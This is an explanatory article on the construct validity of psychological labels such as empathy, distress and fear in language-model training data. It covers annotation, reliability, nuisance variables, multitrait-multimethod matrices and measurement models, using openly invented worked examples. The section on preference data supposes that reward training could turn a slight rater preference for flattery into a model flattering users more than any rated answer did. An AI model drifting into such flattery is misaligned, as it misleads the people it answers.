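# Validity of psychological constructs and labels in datasets used to train language models

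## What a psychological label is and how it reaches a language model

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce or classify more text. Some training data carries psychological labels, such as "sadness" on a forum post, "empathetic" on a reply, or "harmful" on an answer. An annotator (the person who assigns labels) asked to name the emotion in the message "Dad's back in hospital and I've cried all day. I don't know who to talk to." will probably choose "sadness". If asked how well the writer is coping, the same annotator may choose "distress". If asked what the writer wants from the reader, the annotator would choose "seeking support". All three answers are reasonable, but a model learns something different from each.

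### Constructs, labels and components

Sadness, distress and the wish for support are constructs, attributes that people cannot observe directly and must infer from indicators, here the crying and the lack of anyone to talk to. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". An operationalization is the procedure that turns the construct into a label. It includes the question, the guideline, the scale and the rule for combining several annotators' answers. The label is the resulting category or score. An annotator or a model attaches it to a text, and another model learns from it.

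People easily confuse a construct with its operationalization. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, which introduced computer scientists to measurement theory from the social sciences, give the example of socioeconomic status. Income is a convenient proxy for it, but an artist with a large fortune and a small income has a higher status than the income suggests. With text, small procedural choices create similar gaps. If two annotators choose "sadness" for the hospital message and a third chooses "distress", a majority rule stores "sadness" and discards the third answer. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed a researcher whose team coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The team had annotators judge longer passages because this raised agreement. As a result, it lost track of how often a lawyer repeated a sexual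 remark, though the repetition was part of why the remark mattered.

A label on a text does not specify whose attribute it describes. The label "sadness" could refer to the writer's state, what the words express, or what a reader feels.

Many constructs have components, which are parts that can be defined separately. On most accounts, empathy includes perspective-taking (working out how a situation looks to the other person) and some form of concern for that person, though researchers dispute the full list. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares four frameworks for rating empathic conversation, which have 21 sub-components in total. A composite label merges several components into one category or score. Suppose one reply to the hospital message is exactly right about the situation but cold, while another is warm but wrong about it. Both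 might receive a 3 out of 5 for empathy, and a model given only that score cannot determine which quality earned it.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement of the same item gives the same result. A second annotator can repeat the measurement (inter-rater reliability), or the same annotator can repeat it later (test-retest reliability). Dataset builders very rarely check test-retest reliability. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported it. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a label as a measure of the construct it names.

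An invented case shows how far the two can come apart. Two annotators judge 100 chatbot replies for empathy. Their guideline tells them to mark a reply as empathetic if it contains an expression of sympathy such as "I'm sorry to hear that". Each annotator marks 50 replies, and they give the same answer on 96 of the 100. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects this figure for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

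kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.96 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.92

Under this guideline, "I'm sorry to hear that. Please restart your router" counts as empathetic, but "With your dad so ill, anyone would be worn out" does not. The agreement of 0.92, which most researchers would be very happy with, therefore shows that the annotators consistently detected a stock phrase rather than empathy.

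Hiring more annotators would not remove an error that the guideline introduces into all their scores. Jacobs and Wallach write a measurement as the true value plus an error, and if the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true value. But if the guideline shifts every annotator's score by the same amount b, annotator n's score is t + b + eₙ, where t is the true value and eₙ is the annotator's own random error. Averaging many scores cancels the random errors, so the result approaches t + b instead of t.

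Jacobs and Wallach also describe a real case in which American health systems used statistical models to find the patients who most needed extra care. Many of these models used the cost of a patient's care as the measure of need. Costs are easy to count, but they also depend on whether a patient can get care at all, and Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients that one such model selected for extra help were Black.

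The distinction between reliability and validity also affects how a flawed measure can be fixed. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), which discusses measures of bias in language technology, points out that an unreliable measure may still rest on a sound idea of the construct, in which case better execution could fix it. If the measure has poor validity, researchers need to reconsider the question itself.

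### Where construct validity comes from

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a publisher should investigate before releasing a psychological test. Correlating a test with an outcome of interest and sampling its items from a defined body of content were already familiar strategies. Cronbach and Meehl, who both sat on the committee, explained what to do when neither strategy suffices because nobody accepts any single outcome or body of content as an adequate definition of the quality being tested. This is usually the case with anxiety and empathy.

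Their example is a "test X" whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. Once somebody claims that test X measures proneness to anxiety, other interpretations become possible, such as that it measures academic ambition, so the investigator looks for more evidence. In the example, test X correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and people with a diagnosed anxiety state score highest among four diagnostic groups. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which makes the ambition interpretation hard to defend. Confidence in the anxiety interpretation comes from all these results together, including the near-zero correlations.

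Several terms that researchers now apply to labels name parts of such a pattern, and each part has formal tests. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct, as between test X and the older anxiety scale. Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure is distinct from measures of other constructs and from nuisance variables, which are properties such as topic, length or dialect that affect the label without belonging to the construct. Discriminant validity would be poor if "distress" labels depended mostly on whether a message contained the word "hospital". Content validity is the degree to which a measure covers all the components of a construct and nothing else. Criterion validity is the degree to which a measure predicts an outcome outside the labelling task that the construct should predict, such as whether the writer of a "distress" message later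 contacts a helpline. A measure has measurement invariance if it works the same way across groups, settings or datasets, so that a 4 for distress means the same in a teenager's message as in a pensioner's.

Widely used datasets often lack much of this evidence. GoEmotions, which is often used to train emotion classifiers, contains about 54,000 Reddit comments with labels for 27 emotions and a neutral category. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), a review, notes that GoEmotions reports agreement between raters. It finds no explicit test of whether the labels are distinct from topic, style or length, and no check against an outcome other than label prediction.

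Psychologists at first treated content, criterion and construct validity as separate kinds that a test developer could choose among. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that all three contribute to one judgement about what a score means and how people may use it. He distinguished six aspects of that judgement (content, substantive, structural, generalizability, external and consequential) and two main threats to validity. The threats are construct underrepresentation, where the measure is too narrow to cover the whole construct, and construct-irrelevant variance, where something outside the construct affects the scores. The stock-phrase guideline has both problems, because it leaves out understanding and rewards a polite formula. Messick used "score" for any coding of observed regularities, including ratings of objects and situations as well as people, so his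 account extends to labels on texts.

Professional guidance in the United States is similar. The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition attaches validity to an interpretation of scores for a proposed use, and it treats the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. (The three bodies named a committee to revise that edition in June 2024, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024).) A "distress" label in training data may rank messages well enough for a helpline to decide which to answer first. A developer who uses the same label to train a chatbot, rewarding replies after which users sound less distressed, has proposed a new use and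 needs new evidence, because users might sound calmer either because the chatbot helped them or because they gave up on explaining.

Some theorists find this too broad. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* takes up a narrower definition from Denny Borsboom and colleagues, in which a measure is valid to the extent that differences in scores correspond to differences in the construct. The social consequences of using a label are then a separate matter from validity. The stock-phrase guideline fails under both definitions.

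### Same name, different name

The jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures capture the same construct because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they capture different constructs because their names differ. Kelley (1927), in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, took "jingle" from a Professor Aikins, whom the psychologist Edward Thorndike had quoted in 1904, and coined "jangle" himself. He objected to treating school achievement and intelligence as two things, because he estimated that the tests of them shared 90% of what they measured.

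Emotion datasets provide a modern example of the jingle fallacy, the assumption that things with the same name are the same. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) trained classifiers on three English datasets that all have a label called "fear". They used RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters and is far smaller than a conversational system. On the same 2,765 texts, the classifier trained on a social-media dataset called BRIGHTER marked 71% as fearful, while the one trained on GoEmotions marked 8%. An estimate of how many posts are fearful would therefore depend heavily on which classifier was used. The two classifiers largely agreed on which texts were more fearful than others, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be an identical order), so they differed mostly in the threshold for applying the label. For "surprise", the weakest rank correlation between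 two classifiers was only 0.33, which suggests that the datasets use that label for rather different things.

EmpatheticDialogues, a set of conversations that crowd workers wrote around 32 emotion labels, contains a possible jangle in its separate labels "Angry" and "Furious". *EmplifAI* (2026), which describes a Japanese dataset of medical dialogues, singles out this division as a major issue. Fury may be strong anger, in which case one scale of intensity would serve better than two categories. The words alone cannot settle this. Kelley granted that a writer can imagine a man who is "fearful but not cowardly", but he doubted that anyone could sort ordinary people on the two traits separately. Similarly, data are needed to determine whether annotators can sort ordinary messages into "angry" and "furious".

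### Four routes from label to model

A model has millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs the model on an example, compares its output with a target and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the output closer to the target. This is repeated many times. In most training, the model receives the target but not the guideline the annotators followed, so whatever they understood by "empathy" reaches the model only as a pattern in the targets. This happens in four main ways.

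The most direct route is the supervised classifier, the kind of model that Öhman and Koufakou tested. It takes a text and gives a probability for each label, say 0.8 for "sadness". A cut-off, which the developer often tunes on data held out from training, converts the probability into a yes or no. The classifier is trained to match the annotators' labels, and it will use any feature of the text that helps it do so. If annotators tended to mark long messages as distressed, the classifier learns to treat length as a sign of distress. Such a classifier does not hold conversations, but developers can use its output to shape models that do.

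Fine-tuning affects how a model converses. A conversational model usually begins by learning to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of example exchanges so that it produces similar replies. Labels determine what goes into that set. A developer may keep only the replies that raters scored 4 or 5 for empathy, or may ask a writer or another model to make plain replies "more empathetic". The model imitates whatever the chosen replies have in common, even if the word "empathy" never appears in them. Under the stock-phrase guideline, that would include opening with "I'm sorry to hear that".

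A third route runs through preference data: judgements of which of two responses is better, or ratings of single responses. Harvey and colleagues count the choice between two AI responses as annotation like any other, and "better" is about as composite as a label can be, since accuracy, warmth, tone and length may all enter into it. From these judgements developers train a reward model, which reads a response and gives it a score r. In the usual form, the scores have to reproduce the annotators' choices through the formula

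P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores imply that annotators are equally likely to choose either response, and a 2-point lead for A implies that they would choose A about 88% of the time. The language model then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. (Some methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly.) Training on scores carries a different risk from fine-tuning on fixed examples because it pushes the model towards whatever scores well. A small preference for flattery in the scores could grow into a habit, and the model could end up writing responses more flattering than any the annotators saw.

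The remaining route is labelling by a model. People can label thousands of texts, but training data may run to billions, so developers have a classifier or a large language model do the labelling or filter out texts that it marks as "toxic" or "harmful". This applies one operationalization to far more text than any person will read, and it adds sources of error. Harvey and colleagues report research in which small changes in the wording of the instructions produced dramatically different labels from language models, and other work in which people who annotated alongside a model adopted its answers when they would have chosen differently alone. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the concepts of reliability and validity to language models that act as judges. Filtering errors are also hard to detect because the wrongly removed texts are missing from the training data. If a filter against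 "harmful" content removes messages like the one about the father in hospital, the model is trained on fewer examples of people asking for help.

Developers can chain these routes together. For example, they may train a classifier on crowd workers' labels, use it to select replies for fine-tuning, and then have a language model compare the results to produce preference data. A fault in the original annotation guideline can pass through every stage, and high agreement among the original annotators would not reveal it.

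## How validity is tested and why a faulty label can pass ordinary checks

Developers usually check a classifier on held-out data. They set aside some labelled texts before training and afterwards count how often the classifier's answers match the labels. In *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues apply the standards of questionnaire research to text classifiers. They find that psychological work with language technology relies mainly on this check, although nobody would publish a questionnaire on so little evidence. A good result shows that the classifier has learned something that carries over to new texts, but not what it has learned.

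### Construct, nuisance and error

A label can be written as a sum:

L = aC + bZ + e

Here C is the construct, Z is a nuisance variable and e is random error, while a and b give the strength of each influence. Real labels have many nuisance variables, and their effects may not simply add together, but one is enough to show the problem. Suppose annotators score forum messages for distress and rate longer messages as more distressed regardless of content. C is then distress and Z is length. If C and Z are uncorrelated, C, Z and L each have a variance of 1, a is 0.6 and b is 0.7, then distress accounts for 36% of the variance in the labels, length for 49% and error for 15%.

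Three imaginary classifiers, each perfect at what it has learned, would do as follows:

| What the classifier has learned | Correlation with held-out labels | Correlation with distress |
|---|---|---|
| Distress only | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Length only | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Both, in the annotators' proportions | 0.92 | 0.65 |

The held-out check ranks the only valid classifier last, below even the one that measures only length. This happens because the held-out labels come from the same annotators working under the same guideline, so they contain the same 0.7Z as the training labels. Held-out data protect against a classifier that has memorised the random errors in its training labels, because those errors do not recur, but the effect of length recurs in the held-out labels.

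Agreement between annotators is as poor a safeguard here as it was under the stock-phrase guideline. The scores of two annotators with the same habit and independent errors would correlate at 0.85, but 0.49 of that would come from their shared response to length. Replacing the people with a language model removes still more of the error. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a large language model scored the same texts five times, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) between 0.994 and 0.996. Yet, as the paper notes, a prompt to check whether a text mentions AI safety does not necessarily measure how worried its author is about it.

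A classifier can also pass ordinary checks while missing part of the construct. Low and colleagues describe a classifier for eating and body-image concerns that fails to recognise the word "anorexia". If that word occurs in one in 200 of the relevant test messages, the failure lowers the classifier's hit rate by half a percentage point, and nobody is likely to notice. They propose a separate test made of expressions that cover the whole construct, where a rare but central word counts as much as a common one.

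To separate the part of the score that reflects distress from the part that reflects length, a researcher needs information that the labels do not contain. They could measure length directly and see how much of the score it predicts, vary length while keeping distress fixed, or measure distress another way. Such work is uncommon. *The Proxy Presumption* coded 17 papers that measure social constructs in text and found none that fully ruled out nuisance variables.

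### The rotation argument

Doing without labels could avoid the annotators' habits, but it may not produce a measure of distress. Language models can turn a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers learned from unlabelled text. *The Proxy Presumption* offers a proof that unlabelled text cannot guarantee that any one of those numbers tracks distress by itself.

The proof imagines that some process G generates each document D from a list of hidden factors, h, which contains the construct c and the nuisance variables z. It makes two assumptions. The factors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance (an "isotropic Gaussian"), so that a plot of them forms a round cloud that looks the same from every side. And training is unsupervised, which means that it depends only on how probable the model makes the observed documents. The argument then takes three steps:

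1. Rotate the factors to get h′ = Rh, where R is any rotation. Because the cloud is round, h′ has exactly the same distribution as h.
2. Define a new process that undoes the rotation before it generates anything: G′(x) = G(Rᵀx), where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation.
3. Then G′(h′) = G(RᵀRh) = G(h) = D. The new process and the rotated factors produce the same documents with the same probabilities.

Training therefore does not favor the version in which distress has its own axis. If length is the only nuisance variable and the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, one axis becomes (c + z)/√2, which correlates at 0.71 with both distress and length. A researcher who used that axis to measure distress would be measuring length just as much.

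The paper concludes that the construct is "inextricably mixed" with the nuisance variables, but the proof does not support a claim that strong. A rotation discards no information, so anyone who knew the angle could reverse it. The proof also depends on the cloud being round. Independent factors with other distributions generally look different after a rotation, and some statistical methods can use that difference to separate them, although non-linear mixing can make the factors ambiguous again.

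The proof doesn't cover supervised training, because labels favour one direction over the others, though that direction is aC + bZ rather than C alone. The rotation argument is therefore mostly an analogy for classifiers and reward models that learn from human labels, and the table of three classifiers is a better guide. These models still need some outside information to separate a construct from whatever accompanies it.

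A further argument in the same paper applies even to an ideal embedding that stores construct and nuisance in separate places. Researchers often compare two texts by the distance between their whole embeddings, and the squared distance is a sum:

‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² = ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖² + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

A developer might collect "empathetic" replies by taking those most similar to one good reply about a father in hospital. A cold reply about a father in hospital may well be more similar to it than a warm reply about a lost job, because the topic matches.

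### Two constructs, two methods

Psychologists met the same problem in ratings of people. In 1920 Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. He thought this unreasonably high and attributed it to a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every separate judgement. He had only common sense to support this explanation, because a high correlation between two ratings may mean that the traits go together or that the rating procedure makes the ratings more alike.

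Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, showed how to tell these apart. They treated every measure as a "trait-method unit", whose scores depend partly on the trait and partly on the method. To separate the two, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates all the resulting scores with one another. In the invented example below, human annotators and a large language model both scored the same chatbot replies for empathy and helpfulness. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

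| | Human: empathy | Human: helpfulness | Model: empathy | Model: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: empathy | (0.88) | | | |
| Human: helpfulness | 0.80 | (0.86) | | |
| Model: empathy | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.95) | |
| Model: helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | (0.94) |

Human and model scores for the same construct correlate at 0.35, which is clearly above zero and so shows some convergent validity. This correlation should also exceed the correlation between different constructs scored by different methods, and it does, but only by 0.05. It should exceed the correlation between different constructs scored by the same method as well, but that correlation is 0.80. Human empathy scores therefore predict human helpfulness scores much better than they predict the model's empathy scores, which means the scores depend more on who assigned them than on which construct was scored. A paper that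 reported only the reliabilities would not reveal this problem. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the constructs to relate to each other in the same pattern under every method, which takes at least three constructs to test.

Real data can look worse, as in a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey that Campbell and Fiske used as an example. Schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78 within the children's ratings, while the same trait correlated at 0.10 to 0.16 across the two methods.

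A measure can also fail because it correlates too strongly with a measure of something else. Psychologists once presented a test of "social intelligence" as distinct from tests of mental alertness. Its subtests correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with mental-alertness subtests of a different type. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data entirely failed to establish social intelligence as a separate dimension.

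The multitrait-multimethod matrix is more informative when its methods are more independent. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between maximally similar methods and validity as agreement between maximally different ones, with a continuum between them. Comparing human annotators' scores with those of a model fine-tuned on them falls close to the reliability end. The two sets of scores might correlate at 0.90, but mostly because the model learned to reproduce the annotators' scores. For empathy, a better second method might be to ask the person who received the reply how empathetic it was.

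It is also not always obvious which variable is the nuisance. A developer who wants accurate answers will treat warmth as contamination in a helpfulness score, while one building a companion chatbot may want to measure it. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore give traits and methods equal status in the analysis. They also object that the original procedure has no formal significance tests and uses raw correlations, which mix measurement error with the relationships being studied. They instead measure each combination of trait and method with several indicators, so that a statistical model can estimate the error and remove it.

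### Correcting for unreliability

A much older formula does part of this job with a pocket calculator. Random error makes two sets of scores more variable without making them vary together, so it pulls their correlation towards zero. If r is the observed correlation and the two reliabilities are r₁ and r₂, the estimated correlation without the error is

r / √(r₁ × r₂)

Suppose annotators score messages for anger and, separately, for fury, and the scores correlate at 0.60. The scores then share 36% of their variance (0.60²), which suggests two related but distinct labels. But if the anger scores have a reliability of 0.65 and the fury scores 0.70, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.60 / √(0.65 × 0.70) ≈ 0.89, or 79% shared variance. The two labels may measure nearly the same thing, with much of the apparent difference between them due to noise.

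The result depends heavily on the reliabilities. With values of 0.80 and 0.85, the same 0.60 would rise only to 0.73, so readers can't correct the correlations between a dataset's labels without knowing the labels' reliabilities. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, but Campbell and Fiske warn that errors within a single method tend to correlate. An annotator who misreads a message and then scores it for both anger and fury will get both wrong in the same direction. These shared errors inflate the observed 0.60, and the correction inflates it further.

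Unreliability does not explain the method effects described above. In the invented matrix, correcting for it raises the correlation between human and model empathy scores only from 0.35 to 0.38. Kelley's word-association test had very low reliability (0.28 to 0.42), but correction raises the agreement between methods only to between 0.18 and 0.28. The same correction raises the correlations between different traits within the children's ratings to between 0.80 and 0.92.

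Even a corrected correlation of 1 would not prove that two labels name the same thing. On a forum where everyone who is frightened asks for advice and nobody else does, "fear" and "seeking advice" would apply to exactly the same people. The two labels would no longer match in diaries, where people can describe fear without asking for advice.

### A composite label with a missing half

The same dependence on the data can hide a missing component. Take an empathy label that is the plain sum of two components, concern (A) and perspective-taking (B), each with a variance of 1 and each counting equally. Let ρ be the correlation between them. A model that has learned concern perfectly, and nothing else, correlates with the label at

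(1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ) / 2)

In training data written by people, the two components might correlate at 0.8, because writers who try to understand someone are often kind too. The model then reaches a correlation of √0.9, or about 0.95. It gets the same result on held-out texts from the same source, so few developers would investigate further.

Noise in the labels makes the gap even harder to see. If the label has a reliability of 0.80, a model that had learned both components perfectly could not exceed a correlation with the label of √0.80, or about 0.89. The model that has learned only concern would reach 0.85. A difference of 0.04 could easily be mistaken for an effect of model size or chance variation between training runs.

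If the model is then applied to replies in which the components are unrelated, perhaps because a chatbot opens every reply with sympathy whether or not it has the facts right, ρ is zero and the correlation falls to √0.5, or 0.71. That correlation may still look acceptable even though it comes entirely from the concern half of the label and the model's scores carry no information about perspective-taking. If the components are negatively correlated, say because a short reply has room for only one of them, and ρ falls to −0.5, the correlation drops to 0.50.

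The same model produced both the 0.95 and the 0.71. It could fit the training data without distinguishing the components, and concern may have been easier to detect because it is often expressed in stock phrases.

### Does the construct cause its components, or consist of them?

Whether a lack of correlation between two components of a label indicates a problem with the label depends on how the construct relates to its components. Measurement theorists have two models of this relationship.

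In a reflective model the construct causes its indicators. Fear makes a writer mention a racing heart and also makes the writer ask for reassurance:

x₁ = λ₁C + ε₁ and x₂ = λ₂C + ε₂

If fear and both indicators are scaled to have a variance of 1, and the indicators' errors are independent, the correlation between the indicators must equal λ₁ × λ₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are how strongly each indicator depends on fear. If both strengths are 0.8, the correlation is 0.64. A correlation near zero would mean that at least one indicator depends only weakly on fear, and the dataset's builder should replace it.

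In a formative model the indicators make up the construct:

C = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + ζ

The term ζ stands for causes that the list of indicators leaves out. Socioeconomic status, the example from Jacobs and Wallach, is often understood this way, with pay and a diploma raising a person's status rather than resulting from it. The model does not imply any particular correlation between x₁ and x₂. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* states that formative indicators "need not be mutually correlated" and that internal consistency (the degree to which the items of a measure correlate with each other) is not a criterion of their validity. Evidence of validity comes from checking whether the indicators cover the construct, whether each one belongs there, whether any duplicates another, how much the total changes when one indicator is dropped, and how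 it relates to outside variables.

Health research uses both models. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* compares them using two questionnaires, the PHQ-9, which covers symptoms of depression, and the EQ-5D, which covers five areas of health, including mobility and pain. It is easy to think of depression as something that disturbs both sleep and appetite, but harder to think of "health" as a single thing that limits mobility and causes pain, since many people have one problem without the other.

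Labels on training data include both kinds. "Fear", understood as the writer's state, plausibly fits the reflective model. The helpfulness of an answer looks formative, since it seems to consist of qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, with no underlying quality that causes them all. Empathy is disputed. If concern and perspective-taking both come from one disposition, a low correlation between them suggests a problem with the measure. If empathy just means having both, a low correlation doesn't make the components faulty, but it is a strong reason not to train on their sum. In that case, a model that has missed one component drops from 0.95 to 0.71.

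Correlations cannot settle which model is right. Stenner, Burdick and Stone, in *Formative and Reflective Models*, make this point about Rasch analysis, a standard technique for building scales from test items. They argue that what causes the variation an instrument detects is a separate question, and that answering it takes manipulation, not just correlation. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* has a similar problem with an index built by counting words in six categories. The categories might be six signs of one attribute or six components of an index, and the paper states that its data cannot determine which. Some methodologists would drop formative indicators altogether. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) answer these critics in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators: A Minority Report*.

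### Messick's account and Borsboom's

Validity theorists also disagree about whether validity depends on what causes a score. For Messick, validity is an overall judgement that comes in degrees and is never quite finished. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives the narrower definition mentioned earlier, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Under this definition, correlations may help a researcher find out whether a test is valid, but they don't constitute its validity.

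Suppose a "distress" label depends only on the length of the text. In a dataset where distressed people happen to write more, the label would correlate with distress and might predict calls to a helpline, but distress would play no part in how annotators assigned it. Borsboom and colleagues would reject the label for that reason alone. Someone using Messick's approach would reject it too, provided somebody had gathered evidence of the role of length.

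Messick's account and the causal account differ over the mixed label, in which distress explains 36% of the variance and length explains 49%. Messick would count the influence of length as construct-irrelevant variance and ask how much it matters for the intended use. On a literal reading of the causal account, the label is valid because distress exists and affects the scores, which is awkward for anyone hoping to train a model on it. *Rethinking psychological measurement* (Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) defends a causal account but requires a causal relationship "of sufficient strength", which makes validity partly a matter of degree. It also distinguishes the validity potential of a procedure from the realised validity of particular scores. For example, an annotation guideline might be able to measure distress when applied carefully, but fail to do so in a batch that tired annotators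 rushed through.

Borsboom's requirement that the attribute exist is useful for anyone defining a label. For example, if "empathy" in a chatbot's reply means a feeling in the chatbot, the label may have nothing to measure. If it means that readers feel understood, the attribute exists in the readers, and the natural way to measure it is to ask them. A composite like helpfulness fits the causal account less well, because on the formative view no single attribute causes the score. The account seems to require checking each component label separately and treating the total as a summary.

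Messick counts social consequences as part of validity, but his position is closer than it first appears to the view that excludes them. He separates harm caused by a contaminated or overly narrow measure, which is a measurement problem, from harm that follows from an accurate measure, which is a social policy problem. If a helpline answers terse callers last because its "distress" labels rise with how much a caller says, supporters of either view would call for a better label.

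### Is agreement with people enough?

*The Proxy Presumption* argues that a nuisance variable can produce the whole correlation between a model's scores and human labels, even one as high as 0.7. Its example is a toxicity classifier that agrees with human annotators because both treat African American English as toxic. The length-only classifier described earlier also scored 0.70 from a nuisance variable alone. Many practitioners would accept a strong correlation however the model achieved it, but the paper asks for evidence that a score changes when the construct changes and stays the same when only nuisance variables change.

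*Text Psychometrics* points out that two measures can agree and both be invalid. It favours testing a measure against an outcome that is beyond dispute, where one exists, but such outcomes are hard to find. One of its studies tries to predict from the early part of a crisis-counselling conversation whether the person is at imminent risk of suicide. The outcome in that study is the counsellor's annotation of the conversation, so the measure is still tested against a human label, although an expert one.

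*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) makes a more careful case for agreement. It argues that if large language models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, and the texts that divide human coders also divide the models, this is evidence relevant to validity, because the models appear to preserve similar information "under the specified operationalization". With that qualification, the evidence would justify replacing a human annotator with a model under the same guideline, but it would not show that the guideline captures the construct. A model that shared the annotators' response to length or dialect would pass both tests.

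The objection holds when the human judgement is itself the target. A company that wants to predict which posts its moderators will remove under its written rules needs a model that matches the moderators, including their mistakes. The company would be wrong to describe the same output as a measure of how harmful the posts are.

*The Proxy Presumption* disputes the expectation that larger, more capable models will solve the problem by distinguishing distress from length. It argues that embeddings from large models still mix everything in the training text, and that even a perfect encoder would preserve the nuisance variables as faithfully as the construct. This argument is persuasive for embeddings, and it also applies to classifiers trained on flawed labels. A larger classifier fits the labels better, so in the invented case its correlation with the labels moves closer to 0.92, while its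 correlation with distress stays at 0.65.

The reply is weaker for a large conversational model that annotates from written instructions. Such a model does not have to learn the annotators' habits from their labels, and a developer can instruct it to disregard length. One way to test whether it does is to have a capable model rewrite a message to be twice as long but no more distressed, then check whether the score changes.

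## What literature reviews find about definitions of empathy and emotion

Most tests of validity depend on a definition. For example, a developer who rewrites a message so that it is longer but expresses no more distress first has to decide what counts as distress. Psychologists have several competing definitions of both empathy and emotion, and researchers who label text for empathy often adopt none of them.

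### Four reactions that go by one name

Edward Titchener coined the word "empathy" more than a century ago, adapting the German *Einfühlung*. The word now covers several reactions that can occur separately. Suppose four people read the forum message about the father in hospital. Ana becomes sad herself. This is emotional (or affective) empathy, an emotional reaction to another person's state. Ben feels very little but works out that the writer is afraid of facing bad news alone. This is cognitive empathy, an understanding of what someone else feels. Carla feels warmth and compassion for the writer, which is called empathic concern. Dev gets so anxious that he closes the page, a reaction psychologists call personal distress. Personal distress is easy to confuse with the "distress" label in the earlier examples, which described the writer of a message, not its reader.

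Many psychologists treat concern and personal distress as two forms of emotional empathy. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index (Davis, 1980), a questionnaire, measures them on separate subscales, and its other two subscales cover perspective-taking and absorption in fiction. Respondents report how they usually react, so the questionnaire describes a lasting tendency, not a response to one text.

There is good evidence that a person's affective (emotional) and cognitive empathy can differ. In *Empathy*, Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014) report that autistic people often appear to have difficulty with cognitive empathy but average affective empathy, while psychopathic individuals show the opposite pattern. They also stress that the two interact, since thinking about someone's situation can change how strongly a person feels about it. Dataset builders therefore can't assume that the two components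 rise and fall together, even if they do in most everyday writing.

Batson (2011), in *These Things Called Empathy*, lists eight phenomena that researchers call empathy and describes each as "a conceptually distinct, stand-alone psychological state" rather than a component of empathy. If he is right, there is no natural way to combine them into one empathy score. A developer who adds concern to perspective-taking has decided which qualities to reward, and has to justify the combined score by explaining why those qualities should be rewarded.

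### Batson's scale

Batson also helped to develop a measure that language researchers often use. In *Distress and empathy*, Batson, Fultz and Schoenrade (1987) distinguished feeling alarmed, upset, worried or troubled by another person's need from feeling sympathetic, moved, compassionate or tender toward that person. They argued that someone who is upset wants relief from their own discomfort, which they can get by walking away, while someone who feels compassion wants the other person to be better off.

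The scale lists such adjectives, and people rate how strongly they feel each one. In *Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories*, Buechel, Buffone and colleagues (2018) gave a seven-point version to people who had just read a news article. Six adjectives make up the empathy score: warm, tender, sympathetic, softhearted, moved and compassionate. Other adjectives make up the distress score. Each participant then wrote a short essay about the article, and their scores became the essay's labels. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) points out that these labels come from the writer rather than an outside observer.

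Six items generally give a more reliable score than one. If the items are equally good and each pair correlates at r, the reliability of the sum of k items is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

When r is 0.40, a single adjective has a reliability of 0.40, while six together reach 2.4 / 3 = 0.80. A multi-item scale also lets a researcher see when one adjective correlates poorly with the rest, which is impossible with a single rating from 1 to 5.

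The empathy score covers much less than its name suggests. None of the six adjectives concerns understanding, so a reader who felt very tender towards the writer but completely misread the situation could get the top score. The adjectives may also measure more than one thing, since later factor analyses (which group items that vary together) separated tenderness from sympathy.

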